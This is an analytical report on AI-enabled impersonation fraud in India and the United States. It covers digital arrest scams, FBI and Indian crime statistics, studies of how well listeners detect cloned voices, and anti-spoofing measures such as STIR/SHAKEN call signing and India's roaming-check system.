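# How India and the United States have responded to AI-enabled impersonation fraud

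## How impersonation fraud works and how much of it uses AI

In impersonation fraud, someone poses as a person or institution the victim trusts, such as a police officer, a tax office, a bank's security desk or a relative in trouble, to steal money or gain access to an account that holds it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, calls this an "imposter scam". Nearly one in three fraud reports the FTC received in 2025 concerned one, and reported losses totaled $3.5 billion (FTC, 2026). A well-known variant in India is the "digital arrest", in which callers posing as police, investigators or judges keep the victim on a video call, sometimes for days, until they have taken the victim's money. No such legal procedure exists. India's Supreme Court heard in November 2025 that the callers had allegedly extorted more than ₹3,000 crore, Outlook Money reported.

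Indian sources give large sums in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million) and place commas to match, so ₹1,05,50,000 is 10.55 million rupees, or ₹1.055 crore. At ₹88 to the dollar, roughly the rate in October 2025, one lakh rupees is about $1,100 and one crore about $114,000. The ₹3,000 crore is about $340 million.

Criminals committed impersonation fraud long before they had AI. Anyone can now cheaply buy software that writes a fluent script, imitates a particular person's voice (voice cloning) or produces synthetic video. A fraud is AI-enabled if it uses any such software, but few records show whether a given fraud did.

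With or without AI, impersonation fraud follows the same four steps. The criminal makes contact, persuades the victim, gets the payment, and disperses the money before anyone can recover it. Different agencies have power over different steps, and hardly any has power over all four.

### Contact

Jain (2025) interviewed Shashi and Harish Sachdeva, retired government employees in Ambala, a city in the north Indian state of Haryana, for *The Digital Arrest Scam That Made India's Supreme Court Take Note*. The couple had visited their bank because a ₹15,000 payment meant for their son-in-law had gone to a man with a similar name. Shortly afterwards, a caller told them that someone was misusing their Aadhaar card, the national identity document, and that they were key suspects in a ₹1,100 crore money-laundering case. Jain does not establish whether the callers knew about the bank visit, but the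 founder of a cyber-awareness charity told Jain that fraudsters pick targets from leaked customer data, such as the records of a pizza chain and an online grocer.

The FTC has identified an American counterpart from thousands of reports. Some of the costliest cases start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. Government impostors also use fake alerts. Reports of government impostors rose 40% in 2025, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, according to the FTC. The texts copy the names of real toll programmes and threaten late fees or a suspended vehicle registration.

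A caller can also make the recipient's phone display a number the caller has no right to use, which is called spoofing. In India the Department of Telecommunications (DoT) licenses the phone companies and can have numbers cut off, while the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) writes the rules on commercial calls. By February 2026 DoT's campaign had disconnected more than 88 lakh (8.8 million) suspicious connections, according to PIB's *Digital Intelligence Platform Driving Decisive Action Against Telecom Frauds* (2026), a release from the government's press office. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has the equivalent job in the US. Its main tool is caller authentication, which verifies that a caller may use the number on the screen. An impostor who has legitimately rented a number passes this check, because it doesn't test whether the caller is honest. Much of the conversation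 also soon moves to WhatsApp or another video app, where rules written for phone calls only partly apply.

### Persuasion

According to the Supreme Court of India in *In Re: Victims of Digital Arrest* (2025), the callers showed the Sachdevas a "Freeze Order" supposedly issued under the money-laundering law, an "Arrest Order" with the stamp of an officer of the Enforcement Directorate (the agency that investigates financial crime), a "Surveillance Order" with forged judicial signatures, and invented proceedings before the Bombay High Court. The impostors also posed as the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal detective agency, and displayed forged Supreme Court orders.

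The rest of the scheme relied on controlling the victims. From 3 September 2025, the callers kept the couple under constant video surveillance and made them ask permission to use the bathroom. When Harish Sachdeva went to a neighbour's house for a friend's prayer service, the callers timed his absence to the second. They also threatened the couple's granddaughter. A psychologist whom Jain interviewed emphasized isolation, since victims who aren't allowed to speak to anyone can't check the story. Initial suspicion did not protect another victim, Shweta Arya. She correctly suspected that a call from "customs" was a scam, but stayed on the line to see where it would lead and spent eight days under the callers' control.

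The fake bank employee in the American pattern takes the opposite role, that of protector, and tells customers that their account is under attack and they must move the money to "protect" it. The digital arrest uses a similar pretext. *Supreme Court Cracks Down on 'Digital Arrest' Scams*, in Open Magazine, describes the usual Indian script, in which the false officer declares the victim's accounts under investigation and orders a transfer to a "safe account". In both scams, victims believe they will get the money back, so they have little reason to hold any of it in reserve. The FTC notes that available funds are often the only limit on the loss.

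No agency controls this step. Governments can only warn people beforehand, press platforms to take accounts down, or punish the impostor afterwards. In India, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), a unit of the Home Ministry, handles most of the warnings and takedown requests. In the United States, the FTC also issues warnings, and since 2024 an Impersonation Rule has let it sue impostors in federal court for refunds and civil penalties. It has brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. Its 2025 targets were businesses with an address where they could be served court papers, such as a bogus tax-relief firm and a health insurance seller. According to Outlook Money, the CBI told India's Supreme Court that the digital arrest gangs work from "scam compounds" abroad, with financial, technical and human pillars.

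### Payment

Between 3 and 16 September the Sachdevas sent ₹1,05,50,000, about $120,000, in several bank transactions. They cashed in their gold to do it. These were induced payments, which customers make themselves because they have been deceived. Each one reached the bank from the right customer with the right credentials.

In Arya's case, by contrast, the criminals made the payments themselves. Jain reports that they took over her phone, broke her fixed deposits early, read the one-time passwords her bank sent, and approved the transactions when the bank's automated line rang to confirm them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the yearly count from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses from a similar crime, account takeover, in which the criminal typically poses as the bank's support staff to get into the account.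 Whether the customer or the criminal made the payment matters a great deal in deciding who bears the loss.

American victims also pay impostors in ways that largely bypass banks. In 2025, cryptocurrency was involved in 5,955 of the FBI's 32,424 government impersonation complaints and $281 million of the $798 million lost. Some criminals send couriers to collect cash or gold. The FBI has only about 725 complaints of this kind, but the losses total $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. Across all types of fraud, people reported losing $389 million through cryptocurrency kiosks, machines that convert cash into digital currency. People aged 60 or over accounted for two thirds of that. When a customer pays by courier or kiosk, the bank can see the cash withdrawal but not where the money goes next.

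India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), supervises both banks and payment systems, so it can set the rules for nearly every Indian payment. The US divides this work among several federal bank regulators, and states license many of the firms that handle money outside banks. The FTC, which collects reports of imposter scams, has no authority over banks.

### Dispersal

Stolen money usually goes first to a mule account, which the criminals have rented from its owner or opened with someone else's identity documents. They pass it quickly through several such accounts, so that each transfer gives investigators another bank to contact. Recovering the money depends on getting one of these banks to place a hold, which temporarily blocks money from leaving the account.

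Victims in India start that process by calling 1930, the national fraud line. I4C runs the platform behind it, the Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System (CFCFRMS), which connects police with banks. The states are responsible for investigations because the constitution puts them in charge of policing, according to a government reply to Parliament reprinted in FinTech BizNews's *Rs54.89 Bn Saved In Over 17.82 Lakh Complaints* (2025). A good deal therefore depends on the local police station. The Sachdevas got free on 16 September, when their daughter helped them switch off the phone, and police opened a case almost at once. Arya's calls to 1930 kept dropping, she needed 20 days to get the police to register her case, and two years later she had heard of no progress.

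In the US, the FBI takes complaints through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers, a procedure it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. State and local police handle many of the cases that follow.

India's Supreme Court has played a role with no American equivalent. After the Sachdevas wrote to it, the Court opened a case on its own initiative on 17 October 2025. The judges wrote that they were "aghast" at the forging of court orders and called on the Home Ministry, the CBI and the Haryana authorities to respond. The Court has since used the case to instruct the RBI, DoT, I4C and every state.

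### AI in the American figures

The Ambala order does not mention AI. The judges described forged seals and signatures, phone calls and video calls. A gang could do all of this without AI, using a scanner, a uniform and a rented room. The callers may have used AI, but nobody recorded that they did. The case, the best-known digital arrest in India, therefore counts as impersonation fraud but not as AI-enabled fraud.

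The US has at least tried to count AI-related fraud. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted that the FBI's report on 2025, released in April 2026, was the first to include AI-related losses. The FBI labeled 22,364 complaints "AI Related", with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment fraud. The figures below compare these complaints with all complaints of the same type.

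| Type of complaint | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 22,364 of 1,008,597 (2.2%) | $893.3m of $20.9bn (4.3%) |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 of 72,984 (6.0%) | $632.0m of $8.6bn (7.3%) |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 of 23,159 (2.7%) | $19.0m of $929.3m (2.0%) |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 of 47,794 (1.2%) | $19.5m of $2.1bn (0.9%) |
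| Business email compromise | 135 of 24,768 (0.5%) | $30.3m of $3.0bn (1.0%) |
| Government impersonation | 260 of 32,424 (0.8%) | $7.1m of $797.9m (0.9%) |

The last three rows are the closest to impersonation fraud. (In business email compromise, the criminal usually poses as a boss or a supplier to get a company to wire money.) Together, the three rows cover about 105,000 complaints, fewer than 1,000 of which mention AI. Scams that frighten grandparents with a grandchild's cloned voice, probably the most familiar example of AI fraud, fall under confidence fraud. The FBI puts losses to such "distress" scams at just over $5 million, but it doesn't separate calls that used a cloned voice from those in which the caller cried without using one.

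The AI label in the table means only that the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the table does not show the share of fraud that uses AI. The label depends on what victims noticed and thought worth writing down. A victim who took a generated voice for a real one has no reason to mention AI, so better imitations are less likely to be counted. People who receive a call also cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote the script.

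The FBI compares AI-related investment losses of $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The FBI may be right, but the comparison is not evidence for its conclusion, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

The label can also overstate the use of AI. A complaint about a fake trading scheme that promised profits from an "AI bot" refers to AI even if the criminals never used any, which could explain part of investment fraud's large share. Other victims may only be guessing that AI was involved. The 26 crime types listed for AI-related complaints add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million. Nearly 8,900 more complaints and $95 million have the label but no listed type, and some of those may also be government impersonation. The 0.8% figure fairly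 represents how often Americans who report a government impostor also mention AI. How often the impostor used AI is unknown and can't be determined from these complaints.

### AI in the Indian figures

India's National Crime Records Bureau, which compiles the country's official crime data, keeps no separate data on AI-driven cybercrime, the Home Ministry told Parliament in August 2025 in a reply reprinted by FinTech BizNews. The bureau classifies cyber fraud by channel. Its 2024 categories, listed in a second reply in July 2026 and reproduced in The Pioneer's *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud* (2026), are online banking, cards, cash machines, one-time passwords, and "fraud call or vishing" (voice phishing), which had 1,264 cases. The bureau has counted fraudulent calls separately only since 2024, and it does not record how much money victims lost or recovered. Police across India registered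 29,758 cyber fraud cases in 2024, 18,922 of them in the state of Telangana. This concentration probably has more to do with which police forces register cases than with where the criminals call.

Other Indian bodies leave the same gap. CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, does not classify incidents as AI-powered, according to NewsMobile's *Govt Lists Measures To Counter AI-Driven Cyberattacks In Rajya Sabha*. The IT ministry told the Delhi High Court that scam content using AI was on the rise. In the same filing, quoted in ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise*, it conceded that "deepfake" has "no fixed definition", which would make deepfake scams hard to count. In a June 2026 advisory reported by Telangana Today (2026), the Home Ministry warned that criminals collect facial footage, sometimes by persuading people to perform for the camera, and may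 use synthetic versions to get past the face checks that protect accounts. The victim might never encounter the fake, which would be shown to the bank's software instead.

### Whether listeners can recognise a cloned voice

How much AI use victims' reports miss depends partly on how well people can tell cloned voices from real ones, which several teams have tested. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial service. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. The median listener answered "same" for all pairs of genuine clips from one speaker, 83% of pairs with a genuine clip and a clone of the same voice, and 11% of pairs from different people with similar voices. Another 300 people heard single clips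 and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They recognised 61% of the clones, where guessing would get 50%, and mistook a third of the real voices for AI.

Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a much larger version of the pairs test, with 1,290 listeners, the voices of 100 celebrities and a newer cloning system. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of responses. This lower rate doesn't mean that people have become better at hearing the difference since 2025, because the clips came from different interviews and podcasts, and listeners matched even two genuine recordings of the same speaker only 69% of the time. They judged two different speakers to be the same person in 26% of responses. In both experiments, clones were judged to be the same person less often than real recordings were, by a similar proportion, but the rate for clones was far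 closer to the rate for real recordings than to the rate for different speakers.

People can be about as likely to judge a cloned voice human as a real one. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, had 50 British listeners judge whether 40 human voices and 40 clones of them were human. The listeners labelled the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from the recordings, which may have made the real voices harder to recognise as human.

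None of these listeners was frightened or on a phone line. In nearly four fifths of the VIPBench trials, the listener could not name the speaker. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people are better at matching voices they know, so a mother might do better with a clone of her son's voice than these listeners did, at least when she is calm.

That matters less when the caller poses as an officer or bank clerk, because the victim has never heard the real one. The Sachdevas didn't know what a particular CBI investigator sounded like, so a criminal automating such a call would need only a plausible voice, not a clone. Evidence is mixed on how well people detect generic AI voices. In another experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners labelled them human 41% of the time, against 81% for real people, so they were much easier to detect than clones. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues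 (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, used generic voices in short scam scripts about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes, keeping the "ums" and pauses. Their 22 participants classified only 37.5% of 16 clips correctly, worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human, and five of the eight human clips for AI. The study used only two human and two synthetic voices, so the score may depend heavily on those four. Still, mistaking human callers for AI could affect the FBI's count, since people might report AI in a complaint when none was used.

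## Signed caller ID in the United States

Spoofing works because a phone shows whatever number the calling side sends with the call. For decades hardly any phone company checked that number, and internet calling made it easy for a criminal to type in a bank's number before dialling. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which told the FCC to make phone companies authenticate their calls. They do so with a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's carrier attaches a digital signature to the call and the recipient's carrier checks it. (STIR is a set of protocols from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. SHAKEN is the phone industry's specification for using them.)

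### How a carrier signs a call

Suppose a bank's fraud desk calls a customer about a suspicious payment. The bank's carrier checks who is calling and which number the bank wants to show, and it can vouch for both because it supplied the bank with that number. It then writes a short token containing the calling number, the called number, the time and a grade, in this case an A, and signs it with a private cryptographic key. The token travels inside the message that sets up the call, along with the address of the carrier's public certificate, and any carriers along the route pass it on unchanged.

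The customer's carrier fetches the certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it, and uses the public key in it to test the signature. If someone altered the number on the way, the test fails. The token includes the called number and the time to stop a criminal from copying a valid token onto a different call. The carrier feeds the result into the software that decides which calls to block or label as spam, and it may also show a mark such as a tick on the customer's phone.

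Suppose a criminal rents an internet phone line and sets it to show the same bank's number. The criminal's carrier has to sign this call too. An honest carrier knows who rents the line but has no evidence that this customer may use the bank's number, so it should give the call a B. The signature will still pass the test, which establishes only which carrier wrote the token and that nobody changed it afterwards. Protection against spoofing therefore depends on the grade, which is a carrier's judgement about its own paying customer.

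The industry calls the grades attestation levels. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from May, sets out the criteria for each.

| Level | What the signing carrier vouches for | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | Whether the customer is honest, and who is speaking |
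| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer | The same, and whether the customer may use the number |
| C (gateway) | It passed the call onto the network, usually without any relationship with the caller | Who the caller is, and whether the number is genuine |

Under these definitions, a bank's genuine call would normally get a B, the same as the spoofed one, if the bank hires an outside call centre whose carrier did not supply the bank's number. That carrier can't confirm from its own records that the number goes with the customer. The "customer" may also be a company that resells phone service, several steps removed from the person dialling. An impostor who calls from a legitimately rented number qualifies for an A.

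### Who may sign, and who gets cut off

To sign calls, a carrier needs a certificate from one of 11 approved companies, which requires a credential from an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA). The applicant must have a revenue form on file with the FCC, hold an industry company code and appear in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC objects that none of these requirements tests whether the applicant is a legitimate business.

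Carriers rarely lose their signing credentials for dishonesty. STI-GA told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently withdrawn credentials only from companies that failed to pay their fees or to supply the revenue data used to calculate them. It had withdrawn others after FCC enforcement, and it said that some carriers accused of giving false grades had corrected the problem. STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) presents speed as an advantage of industry control. It also says that many carriers left or joined the system in 2025 because of FCC enforcement and other orders, which is consistent with the FCC's account that the push to remove dishonest signers comes mostly from the government.

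The Robocall Mitigation Database gives the FCC a stronger means of enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) defines a robocall as an automatically dialled call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Every company that handles US calls must file its plan for preventing illegal calls in the database, and other carriers may accept calls directly only from companies listed there. If the FCC removes a company, its calls can no longer reach American networks. The database opened in April 2021 and held more than 11,000 filings by July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

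Removals often follow a failed traceback. In a traceback, a consortium called the Industry Traceback Group starts from a suspicious call and asks each carrier in turn where the call came from. Carriers have 24 hours to answer. In November 2026 the FCC cut off eight companies that had ignored several of these requests, and gave all other carriers two days from 13 November to stop taking their calls (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). A Denver company lost its access because it never satisfied the FCC about its plans for stopping illegal robocalls (Law360, *FCC Boots Call Provider From US Networks Over Robocalls*).

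A few companies seem to carry most of the illegal traffic. ZipDX, a telecoms firm, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. If the sample is representative, removing a few dozen of the 11,000 would stop most of these calls, at least until the owners registered new companies. Much of the FCC's July notice concerns how to spot bad carriers when they apply, remove them faster and stop them coming back. The attorneys general have also sent the FCC suggestions, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

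Other carriers could also refuse the traffic without waiting for the FCC. Existing rules require them to take reasonable steps against high volumes of illegal calls from the companies that send them traffic. But carriers earn money on the calls they carry, and consumer advocates gave the FCC the example of SK Teleco, whose scam robocalls kept getting through even though downstream carriers had learned from repeated tracebacks where the calls came from.

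### What is in force and what is still a proposal

The TRACED Act required carriers to sign calls on internet protocol (IP) networks, the only ones on which the tokens work, by 30 June 2021. Carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer had until June 2023, but the FCC moved the deadline up to June 2022 for small carriers without their own facilities, which it thought likely to be a source of illegal robocalls. It later extended the requirement to gateway carriers, which bring calls in from abroad, and to the first carrier that receives an unsigned call from the company that originated it.

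Few hardship exemptions remain. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) counted 105 database filings, about 1%, from companies claiming they could not get the signing credential. A fuller check by May 2026 found 338 such filings, and the FCC now proposes to abolish the exemption because hardly any gave an adequate reason. The Act itself contains a much bigger exemption, for any part of a network that can't handle IP calls. The FCC has to deal with that one by other means, such as requiring a different form of authentication there.

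| Measure | Latest FCC action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Signing on IP networks | Deadlines from 2021 to 2023 | In force |
| Database filing, and refusal of calls from unlisted companies | Since 2021, later widened to all carriers | In force; stricter rules proposed July 2026 |
| Caller authentication on non-IP networks | Proposed April 2025 | Still pending in May 2026 |
| Verified caller names, and marks on foreign calls | Proposed October 2025 | Still a proposal in May 2026 |
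| Robocall certifications from internet phone companies that get numbers directly | December 2025 | Adopted |
| Detailed criteria for A and B, and checks on the carriers that supply calls | Proposed May 2026 | Proposal |
| Public scorecard of carriers | Proposed September 2026 | Proposal |
| Ban on direct access to US numbers for several Chinese telecom firms | Vote on 19 November 2026 | Adopted |

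The FCC (2025) said it adopted the rules on internet phone companies because robocallers had used these companies' access to numbers to get around call signing. Phillips (2026) reported in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the ban on Chinese firms was also meant to prevent espionage. The scorecard would let customers compare how well carriers block, label and trace illegal calls, according to Revell (2026) in *FCC proposes Robocall Scorecard to rate how well providers protect consumers*. The checks on supplying carriers would take effect at least 12 months after a final order is published, so no earlier than December 2027 even if the FCC adopted them at once.

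A tick beside an unfamiliar number doesn't identify the caller. According to an FCC summary of the October 2025 caller-name proposal, a carrier that showed its customer a sign that the number was probably genuine would also have to show the caller's name, verified by the caller's carrier. Gateway carriers would have to mark calls from abroad. In the adopted version, the FCC also asked whether foreign calls should be allowed to show US numbers at all, and how to protect callers with good reason to hide their names, such as domestic violence shelters, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025).

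A verified name would address criminals who call from rented numbers, because the name "First National Bank" would have to belong to a bank. But the name would be only as reliable as the carrier's checks, and the proposal ties it to level A. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which supplies call analysis to carriers, told the FCC to fix level A before using it to trigger anything.

### How false A grades arise

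The best-known false A grades went to 3,978 robocalls that played a cloned voice of then-President Joe Biden. Lingo Telecom signed them at level A because its customer had certified that it had a right to use the numbers. The industry standard made this easier because it lets each carrier decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number. The FCC now proposes to recognise that right only if the signing carrier assigned the number itself or the carrier that did so has issued a certificate for it. Such certificates would also help the bank with an outside call centre.

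Several figures in the FCC's notice suggest that false A grades are common. TNS found that in the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave one to 57%. This is strong evidence of false grading, because nobody can have a right to an invalid number. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, reported that 48% of illegal calls had an A. That figure is harder to interpret, because an illegal call from a rented number can correctly receive an A.

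The American Bankers Association studied the situation in the worked example above. It analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half were graded A or B. Every A in the sample was wrong, but a B could be correct if the carrier knew its customer. The FCC's summary of the study doesn't separate the two grades, so the share of calls with false grades could be well below half.

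The National Consumer Law Center and two other groups argued that the FCC was mistaken to treat A-level calls as unlikely to be spoofed, because callers can rent numbers for temporary use (NCLC, 2026). Calls from rented numbers aren't strictly spoofed, but they are no safer for the people who answer.

### Calls that arrive without a signature

Older phone networks can't carry the token. If a call crosses one, the token is lost, and the next IP carrier can sign the call only at level C because that carrier did not originate it. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), trade associations that include many smaller carriers, told the FCC that the system couldn't work properly without rules for connecting networks by IP. Eight of the submissions summarised in TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* also cited non-IP links as a problem, and five cited improper level A signatures.

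Some of the loss may be deliberate. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, said in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* that it suspected some carriers of routing calls over old links to "launder their identity". This would let a dishonest carrier comply with the signing rule without leaving any trace of itself on the calls that arrive. Unsigned calls can currently go through. The May proposals would require carriers to block most unsigned IP calls and forbid them from choosing an old link when an IP route is available.

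TransNexus also publishes the most regular measurements, based on calls that hundreds of its customers receive. The share arriving with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, and in May 2026 the FCC cited this decline as a sign that the problem might be getting worse. But TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) put the share at 54.8%, the highest the company had recorded. The shares it gives for the three levels add up to only 47.5%, a gap it doesn't explain, so the total is best treated as about half.

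TNS (2026) found that the seven largest carriers signed about 85% of their traffic to other carriers, while the other carriers signed about 20%. The Record's *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti spoofing* described most of the smaller companies as failing to comply with the TRACED Act. That may overstate the noncompliance, because the Act exempts the non-IP parts of a network, and TNS attributes the difference to the cost of upgrading.

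Foreign calls are another weak point. A gateway carrier must sign any unsigned call that arrives from abroad showing a US number, but with only a C attestation, because it has no way to know who is calling. In 2020 about half of all tracebacks ended abroad, and the share has since fallen, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. That could mean the gateway rules are working. The American Bankers Association offers another explanation, that criminals set up phone companies inside the United States to start the calls, then connect them over the internet to scammers overseas, so the tracebacks end in the US. Tracebacks also cover only a sample of suspicious calls, so they can't show what share of all illegal calls comes from abroad.

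The TRACED Act covers only services that connect to the public phone network and use North American numbers, so a call from one WhatsApp user to another has no token, and neither does a text message such as a fake toll notice. If a text with a fake security alert persuades a customer to call the number it gives, the customer's own carrier will correctly sign that call with an A.

### What signing has achieved

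The grades appear to carry useful information. In the August 2026 figures, TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-level calls as robocalls, against 3.8% of B-level and 7.8% of C-level calls, so a blocking program can do better if it knows the grade. But A-level calls are so much more numerous that roughly two in five signed robocalls had an A. This estimate comes from multiplying each rate by the share of calls at that level, which gives about 0.5 A-level, 0.2 B-level and 0.6 C-level robocalls in every 100 calls. Among the ten signers with the highest robocall rates, 71% of signed calls had an A.

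Signatures also help investigators find the company where a call began. ZipDX told the FCC that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. In the rest, investigators had to trace the call back carrier by carrier. Even a false A-level attestation identifies the company that gave it, which the FCC needs to know to remove that company.

Bercu (2025), who runs the carriers' Industry Traceback Group, told a House committee that large spoofing campaigns had declined and that getting a spoofed call to a consumer was now "far harder" than when the TRACED Act passed. This is plausible for the crudest kind of spoofing, since blocking software can now use the grades. The bankers' 12,900 calls show that spoofing continues, but without data from an earlier year, the study can't show whether spoofing has become rarer.

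The FCC reports to Congress on the system every three years, and its focus has moved from whether the signatures work to whether carriers sign calls truthfully. In 2022 it judged the system solely on whether it authenticated caller ID, according to Mondaq's *Telephone and texting compliance news regulatory update October 2025* (2025), and found it effective when carriers used it properly, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. Before writing the second report, in 2025, FCC staff asked whether to also count the system's effect on spoofed calls or on all illegal robocalls. That report, as cited in the May notice, acknowledged the improper grades and linked them to mistakes in blocking and labelling.

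Robocall volumes are a poor guide to spoofing or fraud because they include unspoofed and lawful calls. Americans received 3.8 billion robocalls in November 2025, 18% fewer than a year earlier, although the total rose from October after months of decline, according to Briefly's *Robocalls increase, reversing trend*. The share of calls arriving signed was also lower than a year earlier, so the annual fall is hard to credit to signing, though other measures, such as blocking and removals from the Robocall Mitigation Database, may have contributed.

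These figures are an even less direct guide to money lost. At November's rate, Americans would receive about 46 billion robocalls a year. If a robocall had started each of the 32,424 government impersonation complaints the FBI received in 2025, those calls would make up fewer than one in a million. An 18% fall in volume could leave the most profitable calls untouched. Many impostors also dial by hand and speak live, so their calls are not robocalls.

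Loss reports can't show whether signing calls reduces fraud losses. Victims never see the token, so their complaints to the FBI or the FTC can't include whether a call was signed or at what level. Sorting complaints by phone, text or email would show where fraud was moving, but not whether a fall in phone fraud was due to signing or to the same criminals switching to texts. To find out whether signing reduces losses, researchers would need to match reported frauds with carriers' call records, including how the carrier graded or blocked each call.

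The trade site Commsrisk disputes Bercu's claim that the US is succeeding because it punishes those responsible, and argues that the FCC almost never punishes anyone. The eight November removals partly answer this criticism, though a company that loses its network access has not necessarily paid a fine. Bode also blames weak enforcement in *shaken/stir*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, and objects to a related FCC plan to make carriers collect a name, address, government ID number and second phone number from each new or renewing customer. Bode reports that 16 groups have warned about the effect on privacy, including for people who use prepaid phones to stay anonymous. Better identity checks would make an A more trustworthy, but would also give phone companies more personal data.

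## Call blocking and caller identification in India

India's phone system had the same weakness as the US system, but India addressed it differently. DoT has carriers block calls from abroad that falsely show an Indian number, rather than asking every carrier to vouch for every call. To identify callers inside the country, it relies on the identity check required to get a SIM card.

### What the gateway checks

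Calls from abroad enter India through gateways run by licensed international carriers. Overseas gangs posing as police or a courier company once used these gateways to send calls that showed Indian landline or mobile numbers, according to *Tackling International Spoofed Calls*, a November 2025 presentation to the International Telecommunication Union by Sharma, a senior DoT official. These calls cost the gangs very little. *From Crisis to Coordination*, by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), an industry-backed group, puts the fee for delivering an international call in India at 65 paise a minute, less than one US cent.

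DoT first told the gateways to drop calls that showed an Indian landline number, a malformed number or no number. Landline numbers were easier to block because a landline can't be used abroad. But an Indian visiting Thailand can phone home from an Indian mobile number, so a gateway that blocked all calls showing such numbers would also stop travellers from phoning home.

The usual solution is a roaming check, described in *Improving CLI Validity* (2023), a white paper from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. When a call arrives from abroad with a domestic mobile number, the gateway checks with the number's home carrier whether the phone is using a foreign network. The home carrier knows because a foreign network contacts it before serving its customers. If the phone is abroad, the call goes through; otherwise the number must be false, and the gateway can block the call.

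Without a central system, each gateway operator would need a separate connection to every carrier in the country to check whether a number is roaming abroad, since the number may belong to any of them. With a central system, each operator needs only one connection, and the system passes the query on. India's Centralised International Out Roamer system (CIOR) went live on 17 October 2024, after the government set aside ₹38.7 crore (about $4.6 million) for it. Priezkalns (2024), in *India's Communications Minister Heralds Success of Sharing Roaming Data*, attributes the system's success to carriers pooling their roaming records. Sharma adds that it uses pattern analysis and filtering rules, but doesn't explain how these combine with the roaming check.

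DoT could introduce this check quickly because it licenses both the gateways and the carriers that respond to their queries, and it needed nothing from the foreign company that sent the call. However, GSMA warns that the extra queries add load and delay, and that carriers must protect the subscriber information they exchange. Burglars and stalkers could also misuse a system that shows whether a person's phone is abroad.

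### Whether spoofed calls fell by 99%

In February 2026 the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, told Parliament that CIOR had cut spoofed calls showing Indian numbers by nearly 99%, according to the Ministry of Communications' *Union Minister Shri Jyotiraditya Scindia highlights measures* (2026). His reply included the number of calls blocked on the first day but no recent number for comparison. Earlier counts come from another parliamentary reply, reported in Governance Now's *New system has blocked 97% of fake, spam calls*, and from Scindia's remarks in NDTV's *Spoofed Calls Reduce By 97% In Government's Anti-Fraud Initiative*. Unnamed officials gave the most recent version of the claim to the news agency ANI, whose story Webindia123 published as *Spam calls down 99%, 55 lakh numbers disconnected, Rs 6,500 cr saved* (2026).

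| Date | Calls per day | Fall claimed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024, first day | 1.35 crore (13.5 million) | Starting point | Ministry of Communications |
| Weeks after the launch | 4 to 5 lakh | 90% | GASA |
| 3 March 2025 | 4 lakh | Almost 97% | Governance Now |
| July 2025 | 3 lakh | 97% | NDTV |
| November 2025 | Not given | 99% | Sharma |
| February 2026 | Not given | Nearly 99% | Ministry of Communications |
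| November 2026 | Not given | 99%, from 3.5 crore "spam calls" | Webindia123 |

The 97% figure is arithmetically correct, and GASA's own counts imply a larger fall than the 90% it reports. A 99% fall from the first day's total would leave about 1.35 lakh calls a day, less than half the July 2025 figure. That is possible, but nobody has published a count that confirms it. The first day seems a fair starting point, since GASA puts the peak at about 1.5 crore calls a day.

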